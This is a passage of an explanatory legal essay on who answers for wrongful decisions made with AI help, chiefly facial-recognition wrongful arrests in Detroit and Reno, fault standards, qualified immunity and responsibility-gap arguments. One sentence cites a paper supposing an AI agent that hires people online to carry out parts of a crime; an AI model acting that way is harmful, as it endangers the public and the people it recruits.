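# Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions: formal responsibility and enforceable legal liability

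## Formal responsibility and the ways of enforcing it

Police officers, prosecutors, judges and benefits officials make a growing share of their decisions with help from software. A facial recognition search compares one image with a database and returns a ranked list of similar faces. A risk score is a computed estimate of how likely a person is to offend, reoffend or come to harm. Chatbots draft police reports and rulings. An AI-assisted decision is one that a human formally makes after receiving a match, score, draft or recommendation from such software. The rules on these decisions nearly always provide that the human remains responsible, but it is often much harder to tell from them what happens to that human when the decision is wrong.

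Suppose a detective has a blurred image of a robber from a shop's security camera. She runs a facial recognition search, thinks the top result looks right, and arrests a man who was at work in another town at the time. He spends two nights in a cell before his employer's time records clear him. Her department's policy on the software covers responsibility in one sentence, which says that a match is only a lead and the arresting officer makes the decision.

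That sentence gives the detective formal responsibility, meaning that a law, policy or signature names her as the person who decided. She has enforceable liability only if some body also has the power, the evidence and the legal grounds to penalise her or make her pay. If the department kept no log of the search, nobody may be able to show what she saw on the screen or how long she looked at it. If the log survives but the only relevant offence requires that she knew the man was innocent, the log won't be enough to convict her. Even where the evidence would support a charge, a prosecutor who works with her every week may decline to bring one.

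*No One to Blame* (2026), a study of how accountability for AI systems fails, uses the term "nominal responsibility" for a narrower problem, in which the person designated on paper lacks the actual authority to intervene. The detective, by contrast, had full authority over the arrest and could have set the printout aside and looked for a witness. She may still face no consequence for the arrest, so giving the human reviewer real power over the outcome does not by itself make the reviewer answerable.

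### Five things that can follow a wrong decision

The arrested man's lawyer will probably start by trying to undo the decision. The person affected has to begin this process, with a motion to the trial court or an appeal, and show a legal defect in the decision or in how the police obtained their evidence. In England a trial judge may exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair, and the Court of Appeal quashes a conviction that it considers unsafe. US courts can exclude evidence that police obtained through an unlawful arrest, but do not always do so. In *Herring v. United States* (2009) the Supreme Court let prosecutors use drugs and a gun that officers had found after arresting a man on a warrant that was no longer in force but was still listed in a neighbouring county's computer records. The Court held that one instance of careless record-keeping was not blameworthy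 enough to justify excluding the evidence.

Reversal can happen on a large scale. Gless, in *Introduction to Human–Robot Interaction and Procedural Issues in Criminal Justice*, describes a case in Denmark, where it emerged in 2019 that the phone records prosecutors used to place suspects at a location were flawed. Some telephone companies had changed how they processed the data without the police knowing. The authorities ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases, and several people left prison as a result. Most of the errors were human, but a review of this sort only checks whether each outcome can stand. It does not penalize the official who relied on the bad data, who goes on working. The public pays for the new hearing, and the wronged person has already served the time.

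An employer or a professional regulator can, however, discipline that official, usually after a complaint. It has to show that the official broke a rule of the job, generally on the civil standard of "more likely than not". The penalty is a reprimand, lost pay or dismissal. But the organisation investigating the mistake is often the one that bought the software and wrote the policy. If the detective's department never required a second check of a match, she broke no rule by skipping it, and a finding against her would raise awkward questions about her superiors.

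The injured person must bring the claim for damages, which requires a lawyer and can take a long time. In the United States, the usual route against a local police officer is section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue officials for violating their federal rights. The claimant has to prove that the violation and the resulting harm were more likely than not, the same standard as before. The officer is the defendant, but someone else commonly pays. Many US cities indemnify their officers, and in England the chief constable is liable for wrongs that officers commit on duty and pays out of the police fund. When the public body pays instead of the person who decided, this is known as state liability. It can fully compensate the victim and may give the public body a reason to change its practices, but the person who decided may lose nothing.

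In *UKJT consultation*, a summary of a draft statement on liability for AI harms in English private law, the law firm CMS notes that victims usually bear the loss themselves if nobody was negligent and nobody promised a result. The main exception is AI built into a physical product, where the maker can be liable without fault if the product is defective.

A public prosecutor normally decides whether to start a criminal prosecution, and must then prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including any required state of mind. An employer cannot serve a sentence for the defendant, so the punishment falls on the individual. Cases involving AI also fail most easily by this route. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considers proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt difficult, if not impossible, in many such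 cases, partly because so many people are involved in building and using a system. Canato would rely instead on liability without fault outside the criminal law, together with restorative justice, in which those who caused a harm meet those who suffered it and agree on repair.

Loss of office matters mostly for people in senior positions; for the detective in the example, it is the same as dismissal. Voters, a minister, a legislature or a judicial council can remove an office-holder, and what they have to establish varies. A judge may be removable only for serious misconduct after a formal hearing, while a police chief or a minister may have to leave because others have lost confidence in them, without any finding of fault. The office-holder bears the loss personally, but may keep a pension and avoid a hearing by resigning in time.

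These routes operate independently. An employer can dismiss an official whom a jury has acquitted, and a city can pay a large settlement to a man even if the officer who arrested him is promoted the same month.

### The ladder of fault

How well each way of enforcing responsibility works depends heavily on the fault standard, which is the state of mind or degree of carelessness that someone has to prove. Strict liability is the lowest standard and requires no fault, so the claimant proves only what happened and the harm that followed. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and gross negligence means falling very far short of that level of care. Recklessness means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk of being wrong. Knowledge is a higher standard, met when the detective knows she has the wrong man, and intent is higher still,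 met when her purpose is to arrest an innocent man. Legal systems draw these lines somewhat differently. German law, for instance, has no separate grade of recklessness and treats such cases as either conscious negligence or a weak form of intent.

A court can judge the detective by what she ought to have realised for any level of fault up to gross negligence, but for recklessness and above it must establish what she did realise. If she testifies that she believed the match, and the court accepts this, she was not aware of a serious risk and cannot have been reckless about the man's identity. A charge that requires knowledge fails even more clearly. If her belief was foolish, a jury may treat that as a reason to doubt that she held it, but once it accepts that she did, the foolishness is not enough to convict her on either charge.

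JUSTICE (2025), a British law-reform organisation, describes automation bias as a human tendency to rely too much on automated processes over human judgment. This tendency is a well-known weakness of human review, in which a person checks a system's output and has the authority to reject it. A reviewer charged with a crime can use the tendency as a defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) makes a similar point about people whom an AI agent hires online to carry out parts of a crime. Krook argues that their liability is likely to depend on what they knew, because the law treats someone who unwittingly helps with a crime as an innocent agent.

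A detective who sincerely trusted a match may still be found reckless. A warning printed on every search result, a signed training record or an earlier false match she had handled can show that she was aware of the risk. Uncomfortably for employers, a department that teaches its officers candidly about error rates makes them easier to convict of recklessness than one that keeps quiet. The detective's sincerity counts for much less against a negligence claim, because the court asks whether a reasonable officer would have trusted the match. Even then, it may help her if every colleague would have done the same.

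### Immunity from suit

Immunity from suit is a legal protection that ends a claim for damages because of who the defendant is or what job they were doing. It ideally ends the claim before any trial, so the court may never consider whether the defendant was at fault. In the United States, judges and prosecutors have absolute immunity, which bars damages over their core functions even for malicious acts. Police officers and most other officials have qualified immunity, which they can lose.

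To defeat qualified immunity, a claimant must show that the official violated a federal statutory or constitutional right and that the unlawfulness of the conduct was clearly established at the time. Most disputes are about the second requirement, and the US Supreme Court's *Zorn v. Linton* (2026) shows how demanding it has become. Police were clearing a sit-in from the Vermont capitol when Sergeant Jacob Zorn put a seated protester, Shela Linton, in a wristlock and lifted her to her feet. Linton alleged lasting injuries to her wrist and shoulder. A federal appeals court allowed her case to go to a jury because it had dealt with wristlocks on passive protesters in an earlier case. The Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion. The majority wrote that courts generally need to identify a case in which an officer acting under similar circumstances violated the Constitution. The earlier decision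 had only sent a range of allegations to a jury, without holding that any of the conduct was unconstitutional, and as the majority read it, the case did not involve a wristlock after repeated warnings.

Three justices dissented. They read the earlier case as covering the same technique used on the same kind of protester, and accused the majority of effectively requiring a precedent with identical facts. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer* quotes Justice Sotomayor's complaint that qualified immunity had become an "absolute shield" for police. At the same time, the Court declined to review a ruling that gave immunity to Texas officials whom a journalist accused of targeting her for arrest over her reporting.

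Although none of this concerned software, it affects claims about new software fairly directly. The man in the example can cite the old rule that police need probable cause, the level of evidence that justifies an arrest. The detective's lawyers will answer that a general principle is not enough, and ask for a case in which a court held an arrest unlawful after officers relied on a similar match with similar supporting evidence. If the tool is recent, there may be no such case. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), courts have also been free to dismiss a claim because the law was not clearly established, without deciding whether the conduct was unlawful. That leaves the next claimant with no precedent either. Qualified immunity does not affect discipline, prosecution or the exclusion of evidence, so in practice it blocks the claim for damages, the one means of enforcement that the injured person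 controls.

### The gap arguments, and the reply that someone is always in charge

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for its normal use and the manufacturer is responsible if it departs from the manual. A machine that learns in operation changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting, which leads to considerable financial damage. The manufacturer built a sound learning system and could not have foreseen this behaviour, so blaming the manufacturer would be unjust. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such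 machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody is responsible.

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) separates two problems that arise when a robot causes harm, compensation and punishment. The law can provide compensation through strict liability, vicarious liability (which makes one person answer for another's acts) and insurance funds. Punishment is more difficult. When something terrible happens, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer, and deserving it takes intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A robot has no such states of mind, and its makers had none about this harm if they could not foresee what it would do. Danaher called the result a retribution gap and considered it much harder to fill than a gap in compensation. He worried that the public would punish scapegoats instead, a danger close to what later writers call the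 "moral crumple zone", in which a nearby human absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

An obvious reply to both arguments is that the law can always name a human. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) give the purest version of this reply, proposing that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does, even with no causal link to its acts, in return for holding a prestigious office. Others think no such device is necessary. According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the British statement on AI harms, pointed out that in the real world there is a user who decided to deploy the AI. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and attributes any accountability gap to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" rather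 than to the technology.

The reply looks especially strong for AI-assisted decisions. Danaher's argument applies to machines with a good deal of independence, and he accepted that a remotely controlled drone creates no gap, because its controllers remain answerable. When police use facial recognition software, an officer still makes the arrest. Matthias considered having a human expert verify a machine's output and assume responsibility for it, but he dismissed the idea in a footnote about automated cancer diagnosis, on the grounds that if an expert were available for every case, nobody would need the machine. This objection is unconvincing for a face search, because police need the software to compare one image with perhaps millions, but an officer can then find out where one man was on one afternoon. The objection has more force against a risk score, because an official asked to verify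 a probability of reoffending may have little to go on except the score.

Still, naming a human establishes only formal responsibility. If the detective had signed a form on her first day accepting responsibility for every arrest that followed a match, a prosecutor who charged her with a reckless offence would still have to prove that she was aware of a serious risk when she made this arrest. The form would not be evidence of that awareness, and it would not preserve the search log or create a precedent that defeats qualified immunity. Champagne and Tonkens acknowledged that holding people responsible for what they did not cause resembles scapegoating, but argued that informed consent makes it fair. Consent may make it fair, but it cannot satisfy an element of a criminal offence.

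A legislature could go further and make whoever holds the office strictly liable, so that the signature has legal consequences. This is a reasonable way to provide compensation, but a much less attractive basis for serious punishment. Danaher recalls the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for crimes his troops had committed, allegedly without his knowledge. Many people thought the verdict unjust, and later versions of command responsibility were less strict. Danaher notes that a less strict version may again leave nobody to punish.

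The software cannot be a defendant in the human's place. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, attributes many of the legal problems partly to AI systems' lack of legal personality. It adds that when many organisations help build and adapt a system, it can be unclear who is responsible for the output. A rule that makes the final human decision-maker responsible formally removes that uncertainty, but it may also draw attention away from the vendor, the supervisor and whoever wrote the policy.

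A gap can therefore open in AI-assisted decisions in a way that neither Matthias nor Danaher mainly had in mind. The detective was in control of the tool, but she honestly trusted it and lacked the state of mind that punishment requires. This may not always be a defect. If her trust was reasonable, she may deserve no punishment, and whoever gave her the tool without a warning may be the better target. Either way, the sentence in her department's policy did not determine the result. Whether the named human will answer for a particular decision depends on six more specific questions.

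1. Who formally decided? The detective did, under the policy, though a supervisor or a judge may have approved the arrest as well.
2. What duty did that person have? Being told to treat a match as a lead is different from being required to find independent evidence before an arrest.
3. What record exists? The original image, the full list of candidates and a note of what the detective checked would show whether any review took place.
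4. Who can act against them? The possibilities include the arrested man, the employer, a regulator and a prosecutor, each with different powers and different reasons to hold back.
5. What fault must be proved? An honest mistake may be enough for a disciplinary finding and nowhere near enough for a conviction.
6. Who pays? It may be the detective, her department, its insurer or, if every claim fails, the man who spent two nights in a cell.

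## Detroit: eight officials and one wrongful arrest

On the morning of 16 February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff at her home for her supposed part in an armed carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, was getting children ready for school. She spent about ten hours in jail. Eight officials had helped turn a still from a security video into a warrant for her arrest. When she sued, a federal judge had to decide whether one of them, Detective LaShauntia Oliver, should be held liable.

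Judge Judith Levy of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out the events in her *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). On 29 January, Laurence Walker picked up a woman he did not know. They drank together, and he later told police that he had passed out and might have been drugged. After he dropped her off beside a black Tahoe, a man got out of the Tahoe, robbed him at gunpoint and took his car. The next day, a woman returned Walker's stolen phone to a petrol station. Oliver watched the station's footage, thought this woman fitted Walker's description of his passenger, and asked the department's Crime Intelligence Unit to identify her.

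### How the search works, and how many look-alikes it finds

The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) explained to the court how the software produces its ranked list. The software turns the unknown face into a faceprint, a numerical code for the distances between facial features, and scores how similar it is to the faceprints of known people. The right person may be far down the list or missing from it.

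Detroit police searched a state collection of arrest photographs, which held more than five million pictures several years ago. If Michigan police had never arrested the woman at the petrol station, the search could only have returned the wrong people.

Some invented numbers show why the size of the database matters. Suppose that it holds 5,000,000 different people, and that the software wrongly treats an innocent person as a match once in every 100,000 comparisons. The expected number of innocent matches in one search is

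5,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 50.

A system ten times as accurate, wrong once in a million comparisons, would still match five innocent people on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such match is 1 − e⁻⁵, or more than 99%.

If there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in the database, and the software lists her 90% of the time when she is, she will appear in 45% of searches. The first system then lists an average of 0.45 correct faces and 50 wrong ones per search, so about 1 listed face in 112 belongs to the culprit. With the better system, it is about 1 in 12.

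None of this estimates the accuracy of Detroit's software. For example, a department may set its system to return a fixed number of candidates, and a face at the top of the list is more likely to be the correct match than one near the bottom. Error rates also differ by race. The ACLU's brief cites US government tests from 2019 in which Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, depending on the algorithm and the type of search. Woodruff is Black, as was the woman in the video.

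The search on 2 February returned 73 candidates. At most one of them could be the woman in the video, so at least 72 were wrong, however good the software was.

### From 73 candidates to a warrant

The table follows the case from the search to the warrant. The checks in the last column are inferred from the facts, because Levy did not have to rule on what most of these people should have done.

| Official | What the official did | What the official could have checked |
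|---|---|---|
| Nathan Howell, investigator | Ran the search and chose Woodruff from the 73 candidates | Whether the image was good enough to search at all |
| Kamrin Dean, crime analyst | Reviewed Howell's choice | Whether the full list led to the same face without knowing Howell's answer |
| David Collins, manager | Confirmed Woodruff as a lead | Whether Howell had recorded reasons for rejecting the other 72 |
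| Detective Greenwald | Built the photo lineup | The age of Woodruff's picture, and how closely the other five women resembled the suspect |
| Detective Oliver | Led the investigation and wrote the warrant request | Woodruff's current appearance, her movements on 29 January and the tattoo in her police record |
| Captain Anthony O'Rourke | Approved the request | What tied Woodruff to the crime apart from the search and the lineup |
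| Garrett Garcia, prosecutor | Authorised the warrant | How Woodruff came to be in the lineup |
| A magistrate | Signed the warrant | Whether Oliver could explain on oath why she suspected Woodruff |

Three people in the intelligence unit reviewed the search result before it reached Oliver, but nobody produced evidence of how Howell chose one face from 73. Oliver's lawyers pointed to Howell's FBI training in comparing faces, but Levy found that the exhibits they cited showed neither the training nor the method. The image was also poor. The woman was looking to the side, and her hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The ACLU cites research by the psychologist David White and colleagues, who found that people choosing from candidate lists make errors about half the time. Without a record of what Howell, Dean and Collins compared, it is impossible to tell whether the second and third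 reviewers tested the first choice or merely accepted it.

Greenwald then used a 2015 mug shot, although the search had turned up a picture from 2019. Walker picked Woodruff from the six photographs on 3 February. When Oliver asked whether he was sure, he said yes and explained that he had spent hours with the woman. This probably looked like strong evidence to the captain, the prosecutor and the magistrate. They were far removed from the candidate list, and a victim's identification commonly supports a warrant.

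Oliver also had a lead that did not depend on matching a face. On 2 February officers had found Walker's car and arrested its driver. He looked at a picture of the woman, called her Trinidad and told police that they were Facebook friends. Levy's account mentions no attempt to find her through his friends list or to ask him about Woodruff's photograph. Before arresting Woodruff, the team that went to her home received a file with her business's Facebook profile and more photographs of her, so information about her was not hard to find.

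Oliver realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. The woman in the video was plainly not eight months pregnant, and Woodruff had a large rose tattooed on her right arm. Oliver called her superior, who told her to keep the questioning short and find out where Woodruff had been. She testified that she could not disregard a valid warrant, and that the decision to hold Woodruff was above her rank. She tried to reach the prosecutor but failed. At the hearing that day, she told a magistrate that police had the wrong person. The magistrate replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant, and released Woodruff on bond with the charges still pending.

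Oliver spoke to Garcia the next morning. On 18 February, Oliver still asked for a warrant to search Woodruff's phone records. Her request stated that she had probable cause and left out the pregnancy and the tattoo. According to Oliver, she wanted to clear Woodruff further, and police never carried out the search. At a hearing on 27 February, a different prosecutor had no information about a mistaken identity. The charges lasted until 7 March, nineteen days after Oliver, the detective in charge, had concluded that Woodruff was innocent. Although every official involved could move the case forward, Oliver apparently had no power to stop it.

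### Why the detective won

By August 2025 Oliver was the only defendant left, because the parties had agreed the previous November to drop the city from the case. She asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. She argued first that she could not be liable for the arrest because another team had carried it out. Levy disagreed because Oliver had led the investigation and written and submitted the affidavit, the sworn statement supporting the warrant. That was enough involvement for a false arrest claim. Her formal responsibility was therefore fairly clear, and most of the argument was about fault.

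A warrant that looks valid and has a magistrate's approval is normally a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. A claimant can get past it by showing that the affidavit, as written, was too weak for any officer to rely on reasonably. Otherwise she has to attack the affidavit's honesty, under a test that the regional federal appeals court applied in *Sykes v. Anderson* (2010). She must prove, on the "more likely than not" standard, that:

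1. the officer made a false statement, or an omission that created a falsehood, either deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth; and
2. the statement or omission was material, meaning that the finding of probable cause depended on it.

To decide whether a false statement or omission was material, the judge strikes out the false statements, adds the missing facts and asks whether the corrected affidavit would still justify an arrest.

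Woodruff's lawyer first argued that the affidavit was weak because Oliver could have driven fifteen minutes to Woodruff's house and seen that she was heavily pregnant. Levy replied that a court reviewing the strength of an affidavit may look only within its "four corners", at what the officer wrote, and not at what she might have found with more work. The lawyer also cited no applicable law that required an officer to keep investigating when she knew of no evidence pointing to innocence. He quoted an appeals court as holding that probable cause does not exist when minimal further investigation would have cleared the suspect. Levy pointed out that the appeals court was describing one side's argument, which quoted a case from another region. In that case, an officer had ignored evidence he already knew about that plainly pointed to innocence.

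To show that Oliver had been dishonest, Woodruff relied mainly on three omissions. Oliver had not told the magistrate that the lineup picture was eight years old, but Greenwald had chosen the picture, and there was no evidence that Oliver knew its age. She had not mentioned that Woodruff was pregnant, but she did not know that. She had also left out Woodruff's tattoo, which was harder to explain because, before writing the affidavit, she had read a criminal history report that listed a tattoo on Woodruff's upper right arm, and she had seen no tattoo on the woman in the video.

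Levy still found the omission immaterial. The report did not describe the tattoo, which might have been small, faded or out of the camera's view. She accepted that leaving it out "may have been negligent", but Woodruff had not shown that Oliver did it deliberately or recklessly. The materiality finding is reasonable because Walker's confident identification would have remained in the corrected affidavit. The recklessness finding is more debatable, since Oliver had both facts in front of her and a jury might have wanted to hear her explain why she did not connect them.

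Under these rules, a detective who accepts a software lead without checking it has a better defence than one who checks it, finds a problem and presses on. If Oliver had visited the house, seen Woodruff and kept quiet about the pregnancy, Woodruff would have had a much stronger claim. Oliver stayed away, so she had nothing to conceal. The rules are defensible because almost any investigation looks incomplete afterwards, and judges are badly placed to decide how much checking each arrest deserves.

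Woodruff's remaining claims also failed. Levy found no evidence that Oliver had knowingly given the prosecutor false information, and thought her efforts after the arrest could not reasonably count as helping the prosecution. Levy called Oliver's initial refusal to return Woodruff's phone "not sensible", but found that it fell well short of the outrageous conduct that Michigan law requires for a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

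### The argument that Woodruff did not make

The ACLU had given the court a different reason to find the warrant invalid, arguing that the search had made the lineup unreliable. The software selects people because they resemble the suspect. Greenwald then put Woodruff beside five women he had picked by hand, who the ACLU argued looked less like the woman in the video. If the real suspect is absent, a witness is likely to choose the person who looks most like her, so the identification is not independent of the search result. In all three known wrongful arrests of this kind in Detroit, the witness chose the person the software had found.

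In another invented example, 10 of 100 leads are right, and witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when she is in the lineup, which gives 6 correct identifications. If witnesses pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, the 90 wrong leads produce 9 false identifications, so 6 of the 15 people identified (40%) are guilty. If the innocent suspects are close look-alikes whom witnesses pick 40% of the time, there are 36 false identifications, and only 6 of the 42 people identified (about 14%) are guilty. US courts have declined to put a percentage on probable cause, so neither figure settles the legal question, but a witness's identification is much weaker evidence of guilt in the second case.

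Oliver's side had a reasonable answer, since Walker had been with the woman for hours and courts often accept a victim's identification as probable cause. But Walker had been drinking and believed that she had drugged him. The dispute would have made a useful test case, but in April 2025 Woodruff's lawyer told Levy that his client was not adopting the ACLU's argument. Judges usually decide only the points that the parties raise, so Levy left the argument undecided, though she called it compelling and spent several pages on it. She added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had cited an earlier case with similar facts.

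Michigan Public reported that the lawyer, Ivan Land, complained after the ruling that investigators had relied too much on facial recognition, and said he planned to appeal. No appeal decision seems to have followed. NACDL (2026), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, cited Levy's ruling in an April 2026 brief in *Ohio v. Tolbert* without listing any later decision in the Detroit case. An appeal may still be pending, but there has been no report of a higher court changing the result.

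A Kentucky judge has since addressed the question more directly. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a face match, and prosecutors dropped the case when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit or to grant Kilmer immunity at this stage. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and he saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he settled on Osorio.

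Meredith was therefore willing to treat silence about the search as an omission that could matter, a point Woodruff's lawyer had not pressed. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the allegations are unproven. Because Osorio accuses him of relying on the match alone, the ruling does not decide whether a lineup built around a match counts as corroboration. But Michigan and Kentucky share a federal appeals court, and a decision from that court on either question would bind trial judges in both states.

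### Robert Williams and the $300,000 settlement

Detroit had already paid for an earlier wrongful arrest of the same kind. In January 2020 officers arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, for a 2018 theft of watches from a Shinola shop. The ACLU, which helped to represent him, calls this the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Williams spent thirty hours in a dirty, overcrowded cell. He sued the city, its police chief and Detective Donald Bussa.

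In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), Williams's lawyers allege that the search matched the thief to an expired driving licence photo of Williams but not to his current one. They say Bussa then arranged a lineup for a security consultant who had seen the theft only on video. The consultant knew that facial recognition had produced the lead, and she had a still from the video in front of her while she chose. According to the complaint, Bussa mentioned the match in his warrant request but told the magistrate none of this.

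If this is true, the case was much stronger under the *Sykes* test than Woodruff's. Bussa had arranged the lineup and stood a few feet behind the detective who conducted it, so he could hardly claim not to know how the consultant made her choice. Without a real eyewitness, the corrected affidavit would have contained little except a doubtful match. No judge or jury ruled on any of this because the parties settled, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) permanently ended the case.

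The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as the Associated Press journalist Ed White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. Under new rules that the city also accepted, Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a lineup identification, and must have further independent and reliable evidence. Before police hold a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that they have a reason to suspect the person other than the face search result. Either rule, if followed, would have stopped the case against Woodruff as it stood, but the city accepted them more than a year after her arrest.

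The settlement included training and an audit of every case since February 2017 in which Detroit police used the technology to get an arrest warrant. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years, until June 2028. A damages award against Oliver would probably have done less for future suspects.

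The consequences for Bussa are less clear. Williams sought punitive damages from him, but that claim ended with the rest of the suit. The complaint quotes former police chief James Craig telling the city's police oversight board that Bussa had done "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The court's docket lists an internal affairs report from November 2020, but neither the Clearinghouse nor the ACLU mentions any penalty in its case summary.

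Bussa was also a defendant in a suit by Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police had jailed for more than two days in 2019 after a false match. That case settled for $110,000 in 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. Detroit also offered to settle with Woodruff, but they reached no agreement, and she received nothing from her suit.

When she first sued, the department's leaders defended the software, blamed the handling of the lineup and harshly criticized a detective, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The rules adopted afterward make discipline easier, because an officer who goes straight from a match to a lineup now breaks a written instruction. They help a claimant less, since a breach of department policy does not by itself prove a constitutional violation.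 A policy also does not guarantee that officers will follow it. According to Osorio's complaint, the police in Florence had a rule that a face match was only a lead and could not establish a suspect's identity on its own.

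## Reno and Fargo: suing the officer and the city

One detective was the only defendant left in Woodruff's suit because the parties had agreed to drop the city of Detroit. In two newer cases, from Reno, Nevada, and Fargo, North Dakota, the city is a defendant. A claimant must prove different things against a city than against an officer, and a fact that helps one defendant can hurt the other.

### A "100% match" at the Peppermill casino

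Jason Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, stopped at the Peppermill casino in Reno during a break on 17 September 2023. The casino's facial recognition software matched him to a man the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Security staff detained Killinger and called the police. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes the body camera recording, in which Officer Richard Jager tells Killinger he might have a "doppelgänger" but that the software shows a 100% match.

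A score of 100% measures how alike two images are, not the probability that they show the same person, and a close enough look-alike could get the same score. A casino's list of barred customers is much shorter than a police database, but false matches can still add up because the casino checks everyone who walks in. If 10,000 people visit in a day and the list has 500 faces, the software makes 5,000,000 comparisons, as many as one search of the database in the Detroit example. An error rate of one in a million would then produce an average of five false alarms a day.

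Killinger was carrying a Nevada driving licence with his name and photograph. He says he also tried to show Jager a UPS pay stub and his vehicle registration. Jager thought the photographs all showed one man using two names, and suspected that someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles had helped him get a false licence. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager called his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis, who told him to make the arrest so that a fingerprint check could establish who Killinger was. The check did so after Killinger had spent about eleven hours in custody.

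The city attorney's office, which represents Jager, argued that he followed protocol, as Robison (2026) reported in *Reno police made thousands of unlawful arrests using face ID, suit says*. But in *Hayes v. Florida* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not take a suspect to a station for fingerprinting without probable cause or a judge's approval. Jager therefore needed good evidence that Killinger was the barred man before taking him to jail, and could not rely on the jail to supply it.

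Killinger's amended complaint makes further allegations that no court has yet tested. It alleges that Jager filed a report the next day stating that Killinger had given casino security conflicting identification, and that the report did not mention the three forms of ID in Killinger's pocket. City prosecutors then charged him with trespass under the name "John Doe", and a municipal judge found probable cause. The prosecutors later dropped the charge but kept the option of refiling it, and referred the case to a police fraud detective to see whether Killinger had committed identity theft. She concluded he was innocent. Months later, according to the complaint, a sergeant told Jager there was still probable cause for an identity theft charge, but Jager declined to pursue it.

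### Full responsibility, and immunity as well

The *Complaint* that Killinger's lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper, filed in July 2025 named Jager as the only defendant. Jager testified under oath in January 2026. According to the amended complaint, he took full responsibility for the arrest, said it should never have happened, and agreed that a face match needs corroboration, which he did not have.

Two months later Judge Miranda Du, of the federal district court in Nevada, held that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest. Immunity depends on what the law had made clear by September 2023, so Jager's testimony two years later about how he viewed his own conduct could not prevent this ruling.

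Du probably relied on the lack of a clear precedent rather than on a finding that the arrest was lawful, because in the same ruling she let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Under *City of Los Angeles v. Heller* (1986), a city is not liable for an officer's act that violated nobody's constitutional rights, so adding the city over the arrest would have had little point if Jager had had probable cause. Jager could also point to more than the software, since he had compared the photographs himself and thought the likeness striking, and his sergeant had told him to go ahead.

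Three claims against Jager survive: excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence. The force claim concerns the hours Killinger spent in handcuffs, which he says injured his shoulder. The other two largely concern the report and may put Jager at greater legal risk than the arrest. The federal appeals court that covers Nevada held in *Devereaux v. Abbey* (2001) that people have a clearly established right not to face criminal charges based on evidence an official deliberately fabricated, so the novelty of the casino's software does not help Jager against the fabrication claim.

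Killinger still has to prove that Jager knew the report was false. According to the amended complaint, Jager has since admitted that Killinger never presented conflicting identification. Jager may answer that he misunderstood the casino's staff, which would make the report wrong but not fabricated. For malicious prosecution, Killinger must show, among other things, that the trespass charge lacked probable cause and that the prosecution ended in his favor. The dismissal should be enough to show the latter, since the Supreme Court held in *Thompson v. Clark* (2022) that a claimant need only show that the prosecution ended without a conviction.

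The law firm Clark Hill's commentary *Civil rights litigation in Nevada after Mack v. Williams* explains that Nevada's Supreme Court rejected qualified immunity as a defence to claims for unreasonable searches and seizures under the state constitution. Unlike people in most states, someone whom Nevada police arrest without probable cause can therefore have a claim for damages under state law even when a federal claim fails for lack of precedent.

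### When a city is liable

In an ordinary negligence case, a company pays for an accident that its driver causes at work, even if the company did nothing wrong. Section 1983 works differently. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) the Supreme Court held that people can sue a city under the statute, but only over the city's own conduct. A claimant has to prove that:

1. a city employee violated a federal right;
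2. the city had a policy, a custom so widespread that it amounted to one, or a serious failure of training; and
3. that policy, custom or failure caused the violation.

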